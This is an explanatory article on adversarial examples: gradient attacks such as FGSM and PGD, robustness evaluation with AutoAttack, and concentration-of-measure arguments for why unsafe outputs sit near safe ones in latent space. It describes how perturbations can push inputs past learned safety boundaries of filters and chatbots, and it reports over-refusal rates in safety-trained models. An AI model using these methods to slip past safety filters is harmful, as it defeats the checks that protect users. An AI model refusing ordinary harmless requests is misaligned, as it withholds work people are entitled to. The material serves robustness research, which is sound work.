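# Adversarial perturbations in continuous spaces: why safe and unsafe outputs lie close together, and whether architecture can separate them

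## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what is a safety boundary?

Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes) labelled correctly, changed them by amounts too small for a person to notice, and got wrong labels back. They found these changes by optimisation, searching for the small change that most increased the classifier's error, rather than by adding random noise. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the training images.

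An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter a model's output in a way its designers did not want. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) describe a typical case in which a network labels a photo of a panda correctly but mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye.

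In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the earliest cases to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown that adversarial examples existed for the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues independently found much the same optimisation method as Szegedy's group. The image result was strange because the networks were accurate on new pictures. More than a decade later, nobody has removed the flaw. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still call it a major failure mode, and judge that networks are far less robust than human vision, or at least that the changes that fool networks do not fool people.

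### Pictures, sounds and words as points in a space

A neural network does arithmetic, so its input must first become a list of numbers, or vector. A colour image already consists of numbers, three brightness values per pixel, so an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size in the popular test collection CIFAR-10, is a list of 3,072 numbers. An image of 224 by 224, a common size for larger models, is a list of 150,528. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, the whole image is a single point in a space of 3,072 (or 150,528) dimensions, and retouching it slightly moves the point a short distance. A sound recording is also a vector, a long series of air pressure measurements.

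A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and then looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. Models also compute embeddings for patches of an image or snippets of sound, and some put different media into the same space. For example, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, turns both into vectors and scores the match by the angle between them.

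A model's latent space is made up of the vectors it computes between input and output. For generators, which map a latent vector to an output such as an image, the term refers to the set of all possible input vectors. Users usually generate a new image by drawing one of these vectors at random.

Spaces like these are continuous: from any point one can move any distance, however tiny, in any direction, and land on another point that the network can process. A vocabulary is different. No token sits a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog", but a vector does, and the model's arithmetic runs on it just as well. (Strictly speaking, image files are discrete too, since each brightness value usually takes one of 256 levels, but the steps are so fine that researchers mostly ignore them.)

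A map between continuous spaces is smooth if its output changes gradually with its input, without jumps or kinks. A classifier's scores for each class are smooth or nearly smooth, so an attacker can use the gradient, the direction in which a score changes fastest, to guide changes to the input. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, so it stays constant over whole regions of inputs and changes abruptly between them.

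### Boundaries, distances and budgets

The points where the verdict flips make up the decision boundary. Take a toy classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two verdicts, "block" and "allow". Let the score for "block" exceed the score for "allow" by

f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 12.

The model blocks when f is positive and allows when f is negative, so the boundary is the straight line f = 0. At the point (3, 2), f = 9 + 8 − 12 = 5, so the model blocks with a margin of 5. The margin is the chosen verdict's score minus the next-highest score.

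For a linear classifier like this one, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the exact distance to the boundary as the margin divided by the length of the weight vector. The margin here is 5 and the weights are 3 and 4, so the vector's length is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the distance is 5/5 = 1. The shortest path is perpendicular to the boundary and meets it at (2.4, 1.2), where f is zero. Going slightly further in that direction changes the classification. A step of the same length parallel to the boundary, to (3.8, 1.4), leaves f unchanged at 5.

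A point's margin can change without its distance from the boundary changing. Multiplying the weights and the constant by ten raises the margin to 50, but the line does not move and the distance is still 1. A model can therefore be very confident about a point right next to its boundary.

Distance also depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The calculation so far used the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, however many coordinates change. The ℓ∞ distance to the line is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here 5/7, or about 0.71, so lowering both coordinates by that amount brings the point to the line. An attacker with a perturbation budget ε (the largest change allowed) of 0.8 can therefore cross the line if the budget is measured in ℓ∞, but not if it is measured in ℓ2.

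In a deep network the boundary is curved and has no such formula, so people estimate the distance to it by searching for the smallest change to the input that crosses it. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this for GoogLeNet, which classifies ordinary photographs, the average change was 0.19% of the image vector's length. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, it was 20%. The search can miss smaller changes, so the true distances may be shorter. A boundary is thin when ordinary inputs lie close to it, as they did for GoogLeNet.

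On CIFAR-10, the usual perturbation budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which means an attack may shift each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8/255 of the full brightness range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after the strongest available attack within the budget. Salvatore and colleagues examined an ordinary network that labeled 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. A robust accuracy above zero is an upper bound, because someone may find a stronger attack.

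### The learned boundary and the true one

We can call a model's changed verdict an error only if we have something to compare it with. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define the model as a function f and add an "oracle" O, which returns the label that people would give. The boundaries of f and O need not coincide. The familiar kind of attack changes f's label but not O's. An attacker can also change O's label without changing f's. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and models with too much built-in tolerance for small changes kept labelling it a 3.

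The reverse attack works even against a model with a robustness guarantee. One digit classifier was proven to classify 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 in the ℓ∞ norm. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand within that limit, and the model agreed with human labellers on 12% of them. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the model's label would stay the same even where a change to the image had changed the correct label.

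A norm is a crude measure of how much a perturbation changes an input's meaning. Two changes to a photo of a goldfinch can have the same ℓ2 length even though one adds random noise and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple. A better metric would always place inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a metric is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, so the perturbation budget remains a convention.

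A safety boundary is a decision boundary whose two classes are "safe" and "unsafe". The learned safety boundary is the one the model applies, such as the line between requests that a chatbot answers and requests that it refuses, or between pictures that a filter passes and pictures that it blocks. The true safety boundary is the one set by human judgement. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example of a question about how to shoot someone and another about where to shoot a good photo. The questions share a verb but lie on opposite sides of the true boundary, and language models often struggle to separate such pairs. A chatbot can err by answering a request it should refuse or by refusing one it should answer. *RISA* (2026), which presents a method for correcting refusals, gives every prompt a target label, "refuse" or "answer", and defines over-refusal as refusing a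 prompt whose target is "answer".

The learned boundary also appears in a language model's latent space. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) projects a model's internal vectors for prompts to a few dimensions. In this projection, harmless prompts, harmful prompts and prompts that provoke over-refusal form clusters along a border.

The boundary a model learns can differ greatly from the actual boundary between harmful and harmless requests. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, to refuse requests for political manipulation. In one version of the training, the average share of unsafe responses on three general tests of harmful behaviour fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but the model also refused 74% of a set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, up from 2%. Its learned boundary had expanded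 to include many harmless prompts. Training on matched pairs, one harmful and one harmless prompt on the same subject, produced a closer fit. On new pairs, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell slightly, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

Even the true boundary depends partly on policy. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant may run on the same base model and still need to refuse different things within the same topic. People also disagree about hard cases, so the true boundary is best pictured as somewhat blurred.

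An attack can cross the learned boundary or the true boundary, and the two failures are different. If somebody perturbs a forbidden picture until a filter passes it, the picture is still as objectionable as before. It has crossed only the learned boundary, and the failure is the filter's error. If somebody shifts the latent vector of an image generator until its output turns from acceptable to objectionable, the output has crossed the true boundary, and no classifier has made a mistake. A perfect filter would rule out the first failure. It could also catch the generator's picture, but the safe and unsafe latent vectors would remain just as close together. With a chatbot, both failures can happen in sequence. A perturbed request keeps its harmful meaning but crosses the learned boundary, and the chatbot then gives an unsafe answer.

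### What an attacker may know and touch

How much this matters in practice depends on the attacker's access. In the setting that NIST calls white-box, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. An attacker who has the weights can calculate gradients exactly. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights knows nearly as much as a white-box attacker, and developers assume white-box access in their tests to find the worst case. A grey-box attacker has only partial knowledge, for example the architecture but not the weights.

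A black-box attacker can only send queries and see the outputs. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If they include only labels, the attacker can search along the decision boundary by trial and error, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it with full access, and use the result against the target. This often works because different networks tend to share weaknesses, as Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013.

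Attacks also differ in what the attacker can alter. An attacker with an image file can change every pixel. In the physical world, an attacker might use printed eyeglass frames or stickers on a road sign, and the effect has to survive changes in angle and light. Someone typing to a chatbot can only swap whole tokens, so they can't make the tiny changes that work on pixels. Changing the embeddings directly allows tiny changes again, but the attacker has to run the model themselves, because customers of a hosted service normally send text and the service does the embedding.

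Small budgets also assume a particular kind of attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) distinguishes attackers by who picks the starting input and how much of it must be preserved. In the standard setting, the attacker receives a random input and must keep the changed version indistinguishable from the original. Many real attackers have far more freedom. A spammer can write any message that still sells the product, and no reader will compare it with an original. The small-budget setting is still a useful test, because a model that fails when the attacker may change almost nothing will also fail when the attacker may change more, but it is not a good guide to what attackers actually do. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They identified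 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation.

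## How does a gradient carry an input across a decision boundary?

Engineers train a classifier by repeatedly adjusting the network's weights to lower its loss, a number that rises as the score of the correct class falls behind the others. The gradient gives the direction of each adjustment, and the backpropagation algorithm computes it in one backward pass through the network. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the input, and change the image so that the loss goes up. One backward pass gives the slope of the loss along each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

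### One step with the whole budget

Let L(x) be the loss for an image x with a known correct label, and let g₁, …, gₙ be its slopes along the n pixel values. If we treat the loss as a straight slope near x (a first-order expansion), then a small change η gives

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each ηᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. Each term is therefore largest when ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, so the best change is

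η = ε · sign(g),

and the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It moves every pixel value by exactly ε, even where the slope is tiny. Under an ℓ2 budget the best change is a step of length ε along the gradient itself.

For a linear classifier, the method gives the true worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. A maxout network, which is deeper and built from piecewise linear units, misread 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People still read these digits easily, as they are almost pure black and white, though a change of 0.25 would be very large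 for a photograph. An ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change GoogLeNet's label for one photograph.

The same expansion also gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary. Replace the loss with the margin m(x), the correct class's lead over a rival. A move straight against the margin's gradient lowers the margin by ‖∇m‖, the gradient's length, per unit of distance, so the margin should reach zero at

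distance ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖.

This is the formula for the toy classifier with the gradient in place of the weight vector, and the same substitution gives the ℓ∞ version. With many classes, we repeat the estimate for each rival class and keep the smallest, because the class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary.

Curvature makes the estimate inaccurate when the gradient changes much along the path. Suppose the margin starts at 1 and initially falls by 1 per unit of distance, which gives an estimate of 1. If the slope flattens by 0.4 per unit, the path reaches the boundary at 1.38, and if it steepens by 0.4 per unit, at 0.85. If it flattens by 0.6 per unit, the margin falls only to 0.17 before rising again, so this straight path never reaches the boundary, although some other path may. Curvature doesn't always change the best direction, though. For a spherical boundary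 and an attacker restricted to some subspace, *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that the smallest change that reaches the boundary has the same direction, though not the same length, as it would if the boundary were the flat plane touching the sphere at the point nearest the input.

### Many small steps

The obvious response to a changing gradient is to recompute it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in a loop:

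1. Start from a random image within the budget around the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel value by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its slope.
4. Bring any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the valid brightness range, back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

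As a formula,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ)) ),

where xᵗ is the image after t rounds and Π is the projection in step 4. (Despite the name, the attacker climbs the loss. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent the standard attack. On CIFAR-10, it used a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255 and steps of 2 levels. A pixel value that was originally 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the attack starts it at 103 and the slope of the loss with respect to that value stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection brings back to 108. If the slope then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value drops to 106. FGSM can't make that correction because it computes the gradient only once.

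PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM did on one network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. They also report that for small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD. As the budget grows, successful perturbations align less with the gradient at the original image, and some point partly against it.

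PGD could still get stuck on a minor peak of the loss. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The peaks lay far apart but had nearly the same height, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. This was reasonable for the networks they had studied, but it did not hold as a general rule for testing defences.

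### Why a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound

An image counts as robust when an attack finds no change that fools the model. A better attack might have found one, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means no known algorithm for it stays practical as networks grow.

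An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a proof gives a lower bound. The two are sometimes close. For one digit classifier with a budget of 0.3, a proof guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and the strongest attacks in a large comparison by Croce and Hein (2020) reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. For larger networks, the proven bound is usually far too low to help much, so researchers rely on attacks.

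Croce and Hein wrote *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because those attacks were often badly tuned. Their package, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and has no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with a step size of 2ε and check progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best value has stalled, they halve the step size and return to the best image found so far. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradient; it tries random changes and keeps those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

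The two PGD versions maximize different losses because the first, cross-entropy, is sensitive to the scale of the margin. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, goes flat when a network is almost certain of its answer, and computer arithmetic then rounds the gradient to zero. A designer can cause this, deliberately or not, by multiplying all scores by a large constant, which hides the gradient without moving the decision boundary (an example of gradient masking). Croce and Hein's second loss divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so the constant cancels. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 79.67% against the first version and 41.16% against the second. Another had 89.48% and 0.00%.

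Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. It was more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models and more than thirty points lower for eight. The papers came from leading conferences, and most of the researchers had presumably tried to attack their own models in good faith.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on this package. Croce and colleagues fixed the budgets (8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10) and re-ran every submission themselves. They excluded models that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation before producing an output. Standard attacks do poorly on such models even when the boundary is close, so a ranking would overstate their robustness. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench remains the most widely used benchmark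 of its kind, though it lists no ordinarily trained models for comparison.

Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. It measured 18.50% robust accuracy for a model whose designers had reported 52.4%, but its random search, which uses no gradients, had done much better than its gradient attacks, a sign that the gradients were misleading. When Croce and colleagues restarted that search 30 times instead of running it once, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever the random search lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result, and the leaderboard lists AutoAttack's figure alongside the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

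### Why random noise misses what a gradient finds

Consider a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images in which each of the 3,072 weights is either +0.02 or −0.02. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker who matches every sign shifts the score by

3,072 × 0.02 × 0.031 ≈ 1.93.

Each pixel value contributes only about 0.0006, but all the contributions have the same sign. Now let a coin toss decide whether each value goes up or down by ε. About half the contributions cancel the other half, and what remains has a standard deviation of

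√3,072 × 0.02 × 0.031 ≈ 0.035.

The chosen change and the random one are equally large in both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm, but the chosen one has about 55 times the effect. If an image has a margin of 1, the attacker needs only slightly more than half the budget to cross the boundary. Random signs would cross it only if they deviated by almost 29 standard deviations, which has a chance of less than one in 10¹⁷⁹.

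The factor of 55 is √3,072, and for a larger image with 150,528 values it would be 388. These are the largest possible ratios, reached only when all the weights are the same size. The ratio is smaller when a few weights dominate, because coordinating thousands of small changes then has less effect.

Researchers distinguish two measures of robustness. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines adversarial robustness as the average distance from inputs to the decision boundary. It defines robustness to random noise as the radius of the largest sphere around an input on which random points still get the same label with high probability. A network can be robust to noise but still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

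Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied this combination in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. Their simplest theorem concerns a point at distance d from a flat boundary in n dimensions. If we add noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around the point, the chance of landing on the other side is at most

½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

With 3,072 dimensions and random noise twice as long as the distance to the boundary, the chance that the noise crosses the boundary is below 10⁻¹⁹². With noise ten times as long as that distance, the chance is about one in ten million. Sutton and colleagues extend the result to populations of data and to boundaries with limited curvature. In one model, the two classes fill two overlapping balls with slightly separated centres, and the classifier is a plane between them. As the dimension grows, the classifier's accuracy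 tends to 100%, a small attack can change the label of almost every point, and almost no random perturbation of a fixed length changes a label. An attack that pushes one point some way past the plane also tends to work on other points of the same class.

To test this on real images, they split three collections of small pictures into pairs of classes and trained a separate network on each pair. They attacked every image along its gradient and recorded the length of the shortest perturbation that changed its label. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each image whose label the attack had changed, drawing them from balls with radii up to ten times that length. They also ran two large pretrained networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The noise columns show the share of successfully attacked images whose label also changed under at least one of the 2,000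 random perturbations.

| Test images | Values per image | Fooled by gradient attack | Noise at 2× | Noise at 5× | Noise at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
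| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

Random noise twice the size of a successful attack almost never changes the classification, even in 2,000 tries. However, the results fit the theory only loosely. If the boundary were flat, noise ten times the size of the attack would flip at most 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, but Sutton and colleagues measured about 41%. Curvature may explain part of this gap. Their attack may also contribute, because it searched along a single direction and can therefore overstate the distance to the boundary. By a rough calculation, if the true distance were about 60% of the measured one, even a flat boundary would produce a figure near 41%.

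If the two classes touch, random noise flips a constant share of points however high the dimension. Adding dimensions shrinks the part of the noise that points toward the boundary, but it also shrinks a typical point's distance from the boundary. Random tests can miss the weakness only when there is a gap between the classes, so a classifier can pass such tests because its classes are well separated and still fail against a small attack.

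Training on random noise is also a poor defense. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their maxout network on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and FGSM still fooled it 86.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training. When they trained on FGSM examples instead, the rate fell to 17.9%. On CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues found that even large noise during training gave little protection against attacks and reduced accuracy considerably.

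*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports on random directions drawn only from subspaces of adversarial directions, a case between pure noise and a single chosen direction. The distance to the boundary grew with the number of dimensions, but less than proportionally. A flat boundary would produce roughly this pattern, because a step in a random direction in k dimensions moves only about 1/√k of its length along any one of them.

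### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly. When Szegedy's group first found such examples, people suspected instead that the networks were wildly nonlinear, with small pockets of error scattered among the correct answers. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by at most ε can shift the score by εmn, which grows with n while the change to each input stays tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues said modern networks are nearly linear because designers choose components that are easy to train.

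"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" presents good evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. A single step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is based on a linear approximation, fools many kinds of network. When one digit was moved along the FGSM direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the digit was misclassified over a wide range of step sizes, not just at isolated points. The theory also explains why attacks transfer between models, since networks trained on the same task should resemble the same linear classifier. When a maxout network and a plain linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, a much less linear model that responds only to inputs near a learned centre.

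*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the paper computes exactly which linear pieces lie on the line between an image and its attacked copy. The line crossed many pieces, and FGSM directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did. The paper concludes that the linear explanation is false. Its results do rule out a single linear function describing the whole neighbourhood, but the small contributions can still add up if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes, and counting pieces doesn't measure how much the slopes differ.

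A more damaging objection is that less linear classifiers do not seem to be more robust. The RBF network was Goodfellow and colleagues' best case, and FGSM still made it misclassify 55.4% of digits. It did have lower confidence in those errors, averaging 1.2%, which helps flag them but does not correct them. They also tried deeper networks with enough nonlinearity to resist attack, but none fitted the training data well.

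Some defences even train a network to behave more linearly around each training image. Qin and colleagues' version came fifth for robustness among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues likewise found that robust networks are much smoother than ordinarily trained ones with the same architecture.

These results are consistent with each other if steepness matters more than linearity. A perfectly linear classifier is safe whenever the sum of its absolute weights, multiplied by ε, is smaller than its margin. Near-linearity explains why attacks take little computation and why thousands of invisible changes add up, but not why ordinary training produces functions that are so steep compared with their margins.

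## Why does a smooth latent space place unsafe outputs near safe ones?

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves a limit on how far any classifier can keep its boundary from ordinary inputs, at least for images that come from a smooth generator. If the generator's latent space has many dimensions, most images lie close to an image of another class, however one divides them into classes of reasonable size. Unlike steepness, which is a property of a particular trained network, this limit applies whether a neural network or a group of people does the dividing, so a similar argument works for "safe" and "unsafe".

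### The isoperimetric inequality

Many generators start from a latent vector whose d coordinates are independent draws from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The length of such a vector is nearly always close to √d, which is 10 for 100 dimensions and 128 for 16,384. But its coordinate along any single direction is also a standard normal variable, so it lies within 2 units of zero about 95% of the time, whatever d is. In 16,384 dimensions, about 95% of points therefore lie within 2 units of any given hyperplane through the origin (a flat surface that divides the space in two), even though they are about 128 units from the origin itself.

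A flat plane turns out to be the best case. Let A be any set of latent points, and let A_t be the set of all points within distance t of A, including A itself. Write Φ(a) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Borell and, separately, Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in the 1970s, is:

if P(A) = Φ(a), then P(A_t) ≥ Φ(a + t).

The two sides are equal when A is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a plane. Any other set of the same probability has at least as many points near it. For example, if A has probability ½, then a = 0, and at least Φ(2) = 97.7% of all points lie in A or within 2 units of it.

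The inequality does not depend on the dimension d, but the typical length of a vector grows as √d, so the same 2 units become a shrinking fraction of that length. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that holds a fair share of the probability.

### The theorem for smooth generators

Fawzi and colleagues consider a generator g that turns a Gaussian latent vector z into an image x = g(z), and any function f that sorts images into K classes. Let pᵢ be the probability that a random output is in class i, and let r(x) be the distance, in any norm, from x to the nearest output of g in a different class.

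The generator does have to be smooth. Its smoothness is described by a function ω: two latent vectors a distance t apart must give images at most ω(t) apart. If g has a Lipschitz constant L (the most by which its output can change per unit of change in its input), then ω(t) = Lt. The inverse, ω⁻¹(η), is how far one can move in latent space while changing the image by at most η. The theorem then gives the share of outputs that lie within η of another class:

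P( r(x) ≤ η ) ≥ Σᵢ [ Φ(aᵢ + ω⁻¹(η)) − Φ(aᵢ) ], where aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ).

The proof applies the isoperimetric inequality once per class:

1. Take all latent vectors whose images fall outside class i. Their total probability is 1 − pᵢ, which is Φ(aᵢ).
2. Enlarge this set by the distance t = ω⁻¹(η). Its probability is now at least Φ(aᵢ + t).
3. Subtract the original set. This leaves the vectors of class i that have a vector of another class within distance t, so their probability is at least Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ).
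4. By smoothness, the images of two vectors at most t apart differ by at most η.
5. Add up the results for all classes, which do not overlap.

If no class has a probability above ½, the formula simplifies to

P( r(x) ≤ η ) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2).

Fawzi and colleagues set η = 2L, where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant. The exponential is then e⁻² and the right-hand side is about 0.83, so over 80% of outputs lie within 2L of another class. To judge whether 2L is small, they scale the images so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, which is at least √(d − 1). With L = 1, 2L is about 20% of that length for 100 latent dimensions and 2% for 10,001. The perturbation is therefore small whenever L is much smaller than √d.

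Vulnerability increases with the number of classes, because when there are many, nearly everything around a point belongs to some other class. With η = 2L, the full formula gives 95.4% for two equal classes and 99.5% for ten.

An intricate boundary puts even more points close to the other class. Fawzi and colleagues compare a flat boundary with a checkerboard that divides the latent space into unit cubes of alternating class. In 100 dimensions, at least 99.4% of points in the checkerboard are within 0.05 units of the other class, by their formula. For a flat boundary through the origin, the figure is 4%. They conclude that a classifier is most robust when its boundary is flat in latent space, although the same boundary may be highly curved in image space. The boundary between acceptable and objectionable images is unlikely to be flat in latent space.

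The theorem counts only changed images that the generator can produce. The bound also holds for an attacker who can edit pixels freely, because that attacker has more options. Fawzi and colleagues extend the result to real photographs, whose distribution won't match the generator's exactly. If moving images an average distance of δ would turn the generated distribution into the real one, and ω is concave, then the bound on the average distance to another class rises by only δ. They also show that two accurate classifiers must share many of their adversarial perturbations.

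### How close do trained classifiers come to the limit?

Fawzi and colleagues tested the bound on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. For each dataset, they trained a DCGAN, an early convolutional image generator, with 100 latent dimensions and searched for the smallest changes that altered how a classifier labeled the generated images. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images have a classifier boundary, as a percentage of the typical length of a latent vector or an image.

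| Data and classifier | Test error | Distance in latent space | Distance to another generated image | Distance to any image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, theoretical limit | – | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| SVHN, two-layer LeNet | 11% | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.61% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, theoretical limit | – | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
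| CIFAR-10, VGG | 5.5% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet trained on attacks | 16.0% | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

For ten equal classes, the theorem puts a quarter of all points in latent space within 0.158 units of a boundary, or about 1.6% of the length of a typical vector, which is about 10 units. The classifiers' distances were between about a sixth and two fifths of that limit, so the inequality is fairly close to the behavior of real networks in latent space.

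The theorem gives a much weaker bound in image space. On CIFAR-10, it guarantees that a change of 10% of an image's length can change the classification of a quarter of the images. That is a large change, and one 500 times smaller was enough for the ordinary Wide ResNet. Part of the gap may arise because ω describes the places where the generator changes fastest, which makes the bound looser than necessary. Fawzi and colleagues also had to estimate ω by searching from 100 sampled vectors, so the image limits are approximate. The theorem still allows for classifiers much more robust than these.

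### If one output in a million is unsafe

The following calculation applies Fawzi and colleagues' inequality to safety, which they did not do themselves. Suppose people judge every output of a generator to be either safe or unsafe, and a random latent vector has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an unsafe output. The simplified formula does not apply because these classes are far from balanced, but the isoperimetric inequality itself does.

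Suppose latent vectors follow a standard Gaussian distribution and one in a million gives an unsafe output. That probability is about Φ(−4.75), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, expanding the unsafe set by 4.75 units in every direction raises its probability to at least about Φ(0), or one half. So about half of all latent vectors, or more, lie within 4.75 units of an unsafe one, wherever the unsafe ones are. At least 99% lie within 7.08 units.

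In a latent space with 16,384 dimensions (the size of a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell), the typical vector has length 128, so 4.75 units is under 4% of that length. Two random latent vectors are about 181 units apart. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities and dimensions.

| Probability of an unsafe output | Distance that reaches half of all points | As a share of typical length, d = 100 | d = 512 | d = 16,384 |
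|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 23% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 37% | 16% | 2.9% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 48% | 21% | 3.7% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 60% | 27% | 4.7% |

Reducing the share of unsafe outputs from one in a million to one in a billion adds only 1.25 units to the distance. The distances are also upper limits, because they assume that all the unsafe points lie beyond a single flat plane. In any other arrangement, the unsafe points would be at least as close to the rest by this measure.

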